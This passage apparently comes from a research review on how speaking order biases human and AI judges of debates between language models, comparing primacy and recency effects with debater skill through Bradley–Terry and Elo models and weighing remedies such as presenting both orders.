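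Many debate experiments use two copies of the same model, so the two sides are equally skilled and differ only in the position they defend. Order effects can then be compared with the advantage of defending the truth. The true side won 70.1% of the verdicts in the COVID-19 debates and 57.6% in the debates on scientific developments, but these figures partly reflect what judges already believed. Hearing the debate increased the true side's share by about 7 points for COVID-19 and 16 for scientific developments.

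Style makes a difference of similar size. In the detective debates, Liu and colleagues found that tricks such as jargon, padding and fallacies shifted verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The figure comparable to an order gap is about 17 points, because an order gap is the difference between two opposite conditions, which here are using the tricks and facing them. This may overstate the effect of typical rhetoric, because the researchers kept only debates in which the tricks had changed at least one model judge's verdict.

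Skilled debaters can also help the judge. Michael and colleagues found that judges did better when the debaters were skilled humans than when they were AI models. When judges heard from only one adviser, a more skilled adviser made them less accurate.

### Swapping two answers in front of the same judge

Unlike a person, a model can judge the same debate twice without remembering the first time. Experimenters can therefore directly measure how order affects an individual model by swapping the answers and counting how often the verdict changes.

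The share of verdicts that change when the sides swap order can be larger than the order gap, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose swapping changes the verdict in 20% of debates, with the judge picking whichever side goes last in 14% and whichever goes first in 6%. The order gap is then 14 − 6 = 8 points.

The simultaneous debates judged by Claude 3.5 Haiku put an upper limit on this share. The judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, from 12 debates printed both ways, and on average 84.5% of them favored the same side. The other 15.5% could have split at most 31% of the pairs, because each split pair contains one verdict against the majority. The true share is probably lower, since some pairs must have contained two such verdicts.

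Liu and colleagues also gave the detective debates to six models to check that the rhetorical tricks worked. They did not carry out the comparison of human and model judges that they had preregistered, but their published table allows a small one. The models chose the first speaker in 9 of 24 verdicts on the four debates without tricks, whereas people chose the first speaker 71% of the time. GPT-4.1 Mini chose the second speaker in all four debates, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first in three.

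Nine out of 24 is compatible with chance, so this does not establish recency in models. The models also found the culprit more often when the culprit's accuser spoke second (8 of 12 verdicts) than when the accuser spoke first (5 of 12), the reverse of the human result. This slightly weakens the explanation that the human primacy effect came only from easier stories, because the stories in which the accuser spoke first were not easier for the models. They could still have been easier for people, since a clue that misleads people may not mislead a model.

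### Two language models and six criminal cases

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) directly compares ratings by GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 with the human ratings collected by Wojciechowski and colleagues. The models judged the same six Polish criminal cases on the same rating scale, and the study kept the original comparison between giving one rating and giving two. Each model completed 720 trials, with every trial starting afresh.

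The order gaps below come from the average ratings, with one step on the scale equal to 11 points.

| Judge | One rating at the end | A rating after each half |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9 points | 20 points |
| GPT-4o | 14 points | 20 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 points | 7 points |

Every gap is in favour of the evidence that came last. GPT-4o was at least as sensitive to order as people were, and GPT-5.2 was much less so. The individual figures are approximate, because the program drew a case at random for each trial and some conditions got more of the incriminating cases. The difference between the two models is too large for this imbalance to explain.

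The two versions date from May 2024 and December 2025. Sensitivity to order seems to have fallen between them, but two models from one company are not enough to establish a trend.

GPT-5.2's smaller gap could still matter in a close case. Its ratings of the same case in the same condition had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 steps, estimated from the reported test statistics. Its average order gap was about 0.4 steps, so d is roughly 0.6, about as large as for the human participants. If its ratings were roughly normal and the threshold for conviction fell midway between the two averages, GPT-5.2 would convict about 62% of the time with the incriminating evidence last and 38% with it first.

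The 720 trials also provide less evidence than 720 people would, because running a model repeatedly on the same six cases shows more precisely how it treats those cases, but not how it would treat others. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, barely changed the results.

#### Rating guilt twice

The extra rating moved people further towards whichever evidence came second, whereas it raised GPT-4o's guilt ratings in both orders. GPT-4o's average rose from 3.5 to 4.2 when the exonerating evidence came last, and from 4.8 to 6.0 when the incriminating evidence came last. Bessis and colleagues call this a measurement bias and suggest that the model's earlier answer may have influenced it. GPT-5.2 behaved somewhat more like people, because the extra rating raised its final rating mainly when the incriminating evidence came last.

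#### Asking the models to be careful

The researchers also tried three sets of instructions. In the first, they told the model to act as a legal expert. In the second, they told it to take its time and reason thoroughly, and in the third they added that it should be ready to justify its rating. The second reduced GPT-4o's order gap of 1.5 steps by about 0.3, and the other two made no clear difference. For GPT-5.2, the third increased the gap by 0.4 steps, roughly doubling it.

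None of the instructions removed the effect in either model. The researchers did not test prompts that make a model write out its reasoning before answering, because the extra reasoning would have interfered with the comparison between one rating and two. Their results therefore do not show how order would affect a model that reasons at length before giving a verdict.

### Why a model's bias is a poor guide to a person's

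Several causes of human order effects have no obvious counterpart in a model. People read the first case minutes or days before the second, and they get tired, forget and commit to early opinions. A model judging a debate has the whole transcript in its input when it gives a verdict. It does not get tired, and a week's delay before the verdict would not weaken the effect of the last speech as it did for Wilson and Miller's students.

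Models may also show a recency effect for reasons other than forgetting earlier arguments. Bessis and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from ordinary writing that later statements often update or conclude what came before. People also tend to save their best argument for last, so a model trained on their texts could learn to expect it there.

A model may also prefer a particular label or list position regardless of the arguments. Bessis and colleagues distinguish this bias, which other researchers have found in multiple-choice tests, from the effect of evidence order. The kind of swap Khan and colleagues used changes which answer is "A", which answer is listed first and which speech comes first, all at once. If the verdict changes, we can't tell from the swap alone which of these caused it. Changing only the labels, or only the order of the speeches, would separate these effects.

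The experiment with the Polish cases has a similar ambiguity, because reversing the two halves of the evidence also changes how far each half is from the question at the end of the prompt. The researchers suggest adding filler text to separate the two effects. This would be a sensible test for a model, but the filler would also delay and distract a person.

Similar order gaps in models and people are therefore weak evidence that the gaps have the same cause. GPT-4o and the human participants both had gaps of about 20 points when they rated guilt twice, but the extra rating affected them differently. The gap was much smaller in GPT-5.2, and there is no reason to think that human judges changed over the same period. We learn little about how people would judge a debate format from finding no order effect in model judges, and one model's gap may not hold for the next model.

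## Could order decide a debate between closely matched AI debaters?

Order can reverse the likely outcome of a debate only if its effect on the judge is larger than the better debater's lead. Comparing the two requires putting them on the same scale. Statisticians have solved this problem in sport, where the home team has an advantage unrelated to its skill, and their method also works for debates.

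### A model of merit, order and noise

Suppose a judge picks debater A whenever this sum is above zero:

merit ± order + noise

Merit is how much stronger A's case is than B's. Order is a fixed amount, added if A speaks last and subtracted if A speaks first, so a positive amount means that speaking last helps (a recency effect). Noise is everything else that varies between judges, such as a misread sentence.

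If the noise follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve, this is the Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for order. The model is a standard way to rank competitors from paired contests. In the sporting version, described in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025), the log-odds of a home win equal the difference in merit plus a home-field term. Davidson and Beaver proposed an equivalent formula in 1977, according to *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. Elo ratings use the same curve in different units.

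In this model, order multiplies a debater's odds of winning. Suppose that equally good debaters win 60% of the time when they speak last. Speaking last then multiplies a debater's odds by 1.5 (60/40), and speaking first divides them by 1.5. A better debater, who would win 60% of the time if order had no effect, starts with odds of 1.5. Speaking last raises those odds to 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5), a 69% chance of winning. Speaking first lowers them to 1 (1.5 / 1.5), an even chance.

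The next table applies the same 20-point order gap to other debaters.

| Win rate if order had no effect | Lead in Elo points | Speaking last / first | Average of the two | Order gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 60% / 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| 55% | 35 | 65% / 45% | 54.8% | 20 points |
| 60% | 70 | 69% / 50% | 59.6% | 19 points |
| 75% | 191 | 82% / 67% | 74.2% | 15 points |
| 90% | 382 | 93% / 86% | 89.4% | 7 points |

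A debater who would win 55% of the time without an order effect would probably lose when it speaks first, but one who would win 75% is the favourite in either position. Assuming normally distributed noise gives almost the same results. A debater who would win 60% without an order effect then wins 69.4% when last and 50% when first, an average of 59.7%.

### Order gaps in rating points

With an order gap of 10 points, a debater facing an equally skilled opponent wins 55% of the time when speaking last, the same rate as a lead of 35 Elo points would give (400 × log₁₀(55/45)). A 20-point gap equals a lead of 70 Elo points, and a 25-point gap equals 89. These figures compare speaking last with a neutral position, so moving a debater from first to last has twice the effect.

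A gap of 8 to 20 percentage points, equivalent to 28 to 70 Elo points, seemed a reasonable guess for a judge who hears two opposing blocks and decides immediately. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) rated their four debaters separately for sequential and simultaneous debates.

| Pair | Lead in sequential debates | Lead in simultaneous debates |
|---|---|---|
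| GPT-o3 over GPT-4o | 167 | 146 |
| GPT-o3 over Gemini 2.0 Flash | 161 | 199 |
| GPT-o3 over Claude Sonnet 4 | 102 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 over GPT-4o | 66 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 over Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 101 |
| GPT-4o over Gemini 2.0 Flash | −6 | 53 |

A 20-point order gap would outweigh the lead in three of the six sequential pairings and two of the six simultaneous ones. A 10-point gap would outweigh the lead in only one pairing, the sequential contest between GPT-4o and Gemini. The win rates from the same experiment may depend mainly on debates with a decisive result. If the ratings do too, the true leads are smaller and order matters in more pairings.

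Small changes in how a debater prepares its speeches can help it as much as speaking last. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues let some models write several drafts of each speech and submit the one that another model found most persuasive. Choosing from four drafts raised Claude 2.1 by 79 rating points, about what it would gain by speaking last before a judge with a 22-point order gap. The highest-rated debater they tested with human judges, GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts, was rated another 62 points higher.

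Those ratings came from model judges, and skill differences may look smaller to people. When Khan and colleagues gave human judges debates by the four-draft Claude 2.1 and by a version of GPT-3.5 rated 139 points lower, the results were very similar. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues also found little difference between debaters on tasks with no hidden text.

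When two copies of the same model debate, the only advantage on merit comes from the truth being easier to defend. In the debates on scientific developments, the true side won 57.6% of human verdicts, equivalent to a lead of 53 Elo points. If the true side's win rate were 20 percentage points higher when it spoke last than when it spoke first, it would win about 67% of the time when last and lose its lead when first, winning only about 47%.

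### Random order and fixed order

If a coin toss decides who speaks last, the 60% debater still wins 59.6% of its debates. The loss is small because the debater gains almost as much from speaking last as it loses from speaking first. Even with the 38-point gap estimated from Wilson and Miller's immediate judgments, it would win 58.6% (77% when speaking last, 40% when speaking first).

Order effects matter more for individual verdicts. If order moves every judge in the same direction, a 20-point gap means that reversing the order would have changed one in five verdicts between equal debaters. Developers who train a model on thousands of verdicts may be able to tolerate that. It is a bigger problem when one debate decides an important question, because the randomly assigned order then partly determines the answer.

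Judges' noise also makes a single verdict partly a matter of luck. Adding judges reduces that luck, but it doesn't reduce the effect of order if every judge reads the same version. Suppose the truthful debater would win 55% of verdicts if order had no effect, but wins 45% when speaking first and 65% when speaking second. If that debater speaks first, a panel of 101 independent judges will pick the right side about 15% of the time, compared with 84% if there were no order effect, and a larger panel would be right even less often. If half the panel reads each order, the figure returns to about 84%.

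A fixed order does the most harm when position is correlated with something that matters. For example, if a model always proposes an answer and a critic then attacks it, judges who favour the last speaker will favour criticism in every debate, and more data will not average this out. If a coin toss instead decides whether the truthful side is A or B, always putting side A first is no worse for average accuracy than randomising the order.

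### Using two judges

If judges are noisy, it is hard to detect an order effect by showing the two versions of a debate to different judges and seeing whether they disagree. Suppose equal debaters win 60% of the time when they speak last. The two judges disagree if each picks the speaker they heard last (0.6 × 0.6 = 36%) or each picks the speaker they heard first (0.4 × 0.4 = 16%). They therefore disagree 52% of the time, compared with 50% if order had no effect. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 4,900 debates.

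Recording who spoke last makes the same verdicts much more informative. The last speaker wins 60% of all verdicts and 69% of those in split pairs (36 of 52), and about 100 debates are enough to detect this advantage.

Researchers can also measure noise in model judges directly. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models as judges of legal disputes and reversed the order of the two parties. Eight of the judge models significantly favoured one position in the order, and reversing the order also changed individual decisions in ways that a consistent preference could not explain. To show that the models were not simply unstable, the researchers measured how consistently they answered when given no arguments. Repeating the same arguments in the same order would be a better baseline, since a model may answer more consistently when given only the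 question than after reading two good cases.

That experiment used the pair of advocate models with the largest difference in persuasiveness, to make it harder for position to affect the verdict. Order can therefore change verdicts even when the debaters are not closely matched, at least with model judges.

Disagreement between two judges who hear the debaters in opposite orders is weak evidence of an order effect, but their agreement helps identify the better debater. In the example of the 60% debater, the judge who hears it last picks it 69% of the time, and the judge who hears it first picks it 50% of the time. Both pick it in 35% of debates and both pick its opponent in 15%, so it wins 69% of the unanimous decisions. Without an order effect, those figures would be 36% and 16%, and it would still win 69% of the unanimous decisions. The two shares are exactly equal in this model because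 order multiplies the odds for one judge and divides them by the same amount for the other. If both judges heard the better debater first, it would win only half of their unanimous decisions.

### Where the model could be wrong

The least certain input is the size of the order gap. In laboratory studies, the effect of block order on verdicts ranged from nothing detectable among Maegherman and colleagues' law students to about 25 percentage points among Engel and colleagues' mock jurors. That range is equivalent to an advantage of 0 to 89 Elo points. An effect near the top would reverse many contests between current models, while one near the bottom would matter only for debaters of nearly identical skill.

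#### Rereading

Jurors hear most evidence once, and Engel and colleagues' participants could not go back to earlier screens. A debate judge often has the whole transcript. Khan and colleagues' human judges read theirs on a web page. Of the 16 judges out of 21 who answered a survey, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 81% said they relied mostly on quotations from the hidden text, which the interface marked as genuine or not. A judge who can check a quotation at any point has less reason to depend on whatever came last. But people don't always know what influenced them, and 25% of the wrong verdicts in those debates involved a judge misreading the debate or missing key evidence.

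#### Rebuttal

In a sequential debate, the order effect also includes the value of an extra reply, so it could be larger than in a mock trial with fixed texts.

Several rounds of replies could also reduce the effect. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had a neutral, a Republican and a Democrat agent discuss political topics in all six speaking orders. Order significantly affected the agents' attitudes on abortion, climate change and gun violence, mostly in the opening statements and first rounds. All the agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the concluding remarks, their attitudes tended to be the same regardless of who had started. The study measured the speakers' own attitudes, though, and a judge who only reads the exchange might respond differently.

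#### A constant order effect

The model adds the same amount for order whoever is debating. Evidence from chess suggests this may be too simple. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) analysed US Chess Open games from 2006 to 2019 with a model in which moving first can matter more for stronger players. If debate is similar, more capable debaters may make better use of the last word, and an order gap measured with today's AI debaters would understate the gap for them.

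The difference in skill between the debaters may matter too. *When Order Matters* (2026) tested a strong model and two weak ones that spoke in turn and then took the majority answer. When the strong model spoke first rather than last, it had much more influence and the final answers were more accurate. The influence it lost by speaking last shrank as the gap in ability grew, though a constant order term already predicts some shrinkage, as the last column of the first table shows. The advantage of speaking first is a primacy effect, but the set-up has no separate judge. The first speaker can influence the votes of everyone who follows, which a debater in a two-sided debate cannot do.

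Carro and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the constant term. The second speaker won significantly more than half the sequential debates in every pairing except GPT-o3 against Gemini. If equal debaters won 60% when speaking second, the model predicts 58% for a pair 161 Elo points apart. With 290 debates, a true share of 58% would fall short of significance about one time in five. The exception is therefore compatible with a constant order effect, and the second speaker's estimated share was above half in that pairing too.

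#### Judges who lean in opposite directions

When some judges favour the first speaker and others the last, having two judges hear the debate in opposite orders doesn't reliably cancel the order effect. If the judge who favours the last speaker hears A last, and the judge who favours the first speaker hears A first, both lean towards A.

When the judge is a model, developers can avoid this by showing the same model the debate in both orders. With human judges, they can instead use a larger panel and assign the orders at random, so that the judges' different leanings tend to cancel out.

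### Remedies

#### Both orders

Splitting a panel between the two orders is the best-supported remedy because it works whether judges favour the first or the last speaker, whatever the cause, and it doesn't need an accurate estimate of the effect. However, it requires simultaneous speeches.

Extra judges are useful even if order has no effect. Khan and colleagues combined the verdicts of several people on each question and raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%, depending on how they weighted the votes by confidence. They could not tell whether this corrected judges' mistakes or made up for weak performances by the truthful debater. Showing each order to half of such a panel would add almost no work.

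When only two judges are available, they will disagree in about half of debates between equal sides. Adding a third judge with a randomly chosen order produces a verdict, but that verdict depends partly on which order was chosen. Reporting the debate as undecided is more honest when a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

#### One judgment at the end

Qiao and Lagnado's verdict gaps are equivalent to about 100 rating points when people judged step by step and about 30 when they judged a side's evidence as a set. That comparison was imprecise, but Wojciechowski and colleagues' results were in the same direction.

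*Evaluating the validity of testimony* cites an experiment in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict that then affected their final one. Asking the judge only once is therefore a sensible default for reducing recency, but developers should still vary the order in case asking once produces primacy instead, as it did in Hendrick and Costantini's number task.

#### Interleaving and delay

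Most AI debates already alternate between the sides, but alternating had mixed results in the mock-jury experiments and still leaves one side with the final speech. Simultaneous closing speeches, printed in both orders, would directly address the advantage of speaking last.

The evidence for delaying the verdict is weaker. The recency effect that Wilson and Miller found had almost vanished after a week, but *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* reviews experiments in which recency turned into primacy when the wait was long enough. Anyone choosing the delay would have to guess where a particular judge would fall between recency and primacy.

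#### Warnings

Luchins's early warning about first impressions turned primacy into recency. In the model, a warning therefore changes the order term by an unknown amount, which may be more than the original bias.

A warning reduced a different bias in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, where people gave too much weight to information that speakers had repeated. The measure of this bias averaged 28 points among 47 people who received no warning and about 9 among those told that the repetitions came from speakers with vested interests. The second average is an estimate based on the group sizes and the overall average. The warning removed roughly two thirds of the bias, perhaps because it gave people a specific reason to discount particular statements. A warning that the last speaker has an advantage doesn't give a judge a reason to discount any particular argument.

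The detective debates also suggest that general awareness of rhetorical tricks is not enough to protect judges from them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, participants who said they were familiar with a trick were no less likely to follow the side that used it. The 30% who correctly identified the side using a trick chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%), but found the culprit about as often (52% against 51%). Participants also reported biased arguing in 49% of the debates without tricks and 55% of those with them. Judges told to watch for an order effect might likewise suspect one where there is none and discount a sound closing speech.

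Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, giving judges a checklist that covers the evidence, the logic and each side's replies. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the rest, but most of those who cited it had read one of the two easier stories. In the story of a stolen necklace, 29 of the 34 who cited physical evidence identified the thief, compared with 4 of the 16 who didn't. In the story of a missing quarterback, those who cited it were right 63% of the time, against 76% for the others. A checklist that always directs judges to physical evidence would have helped with the first story and perhaps hurt with the second.
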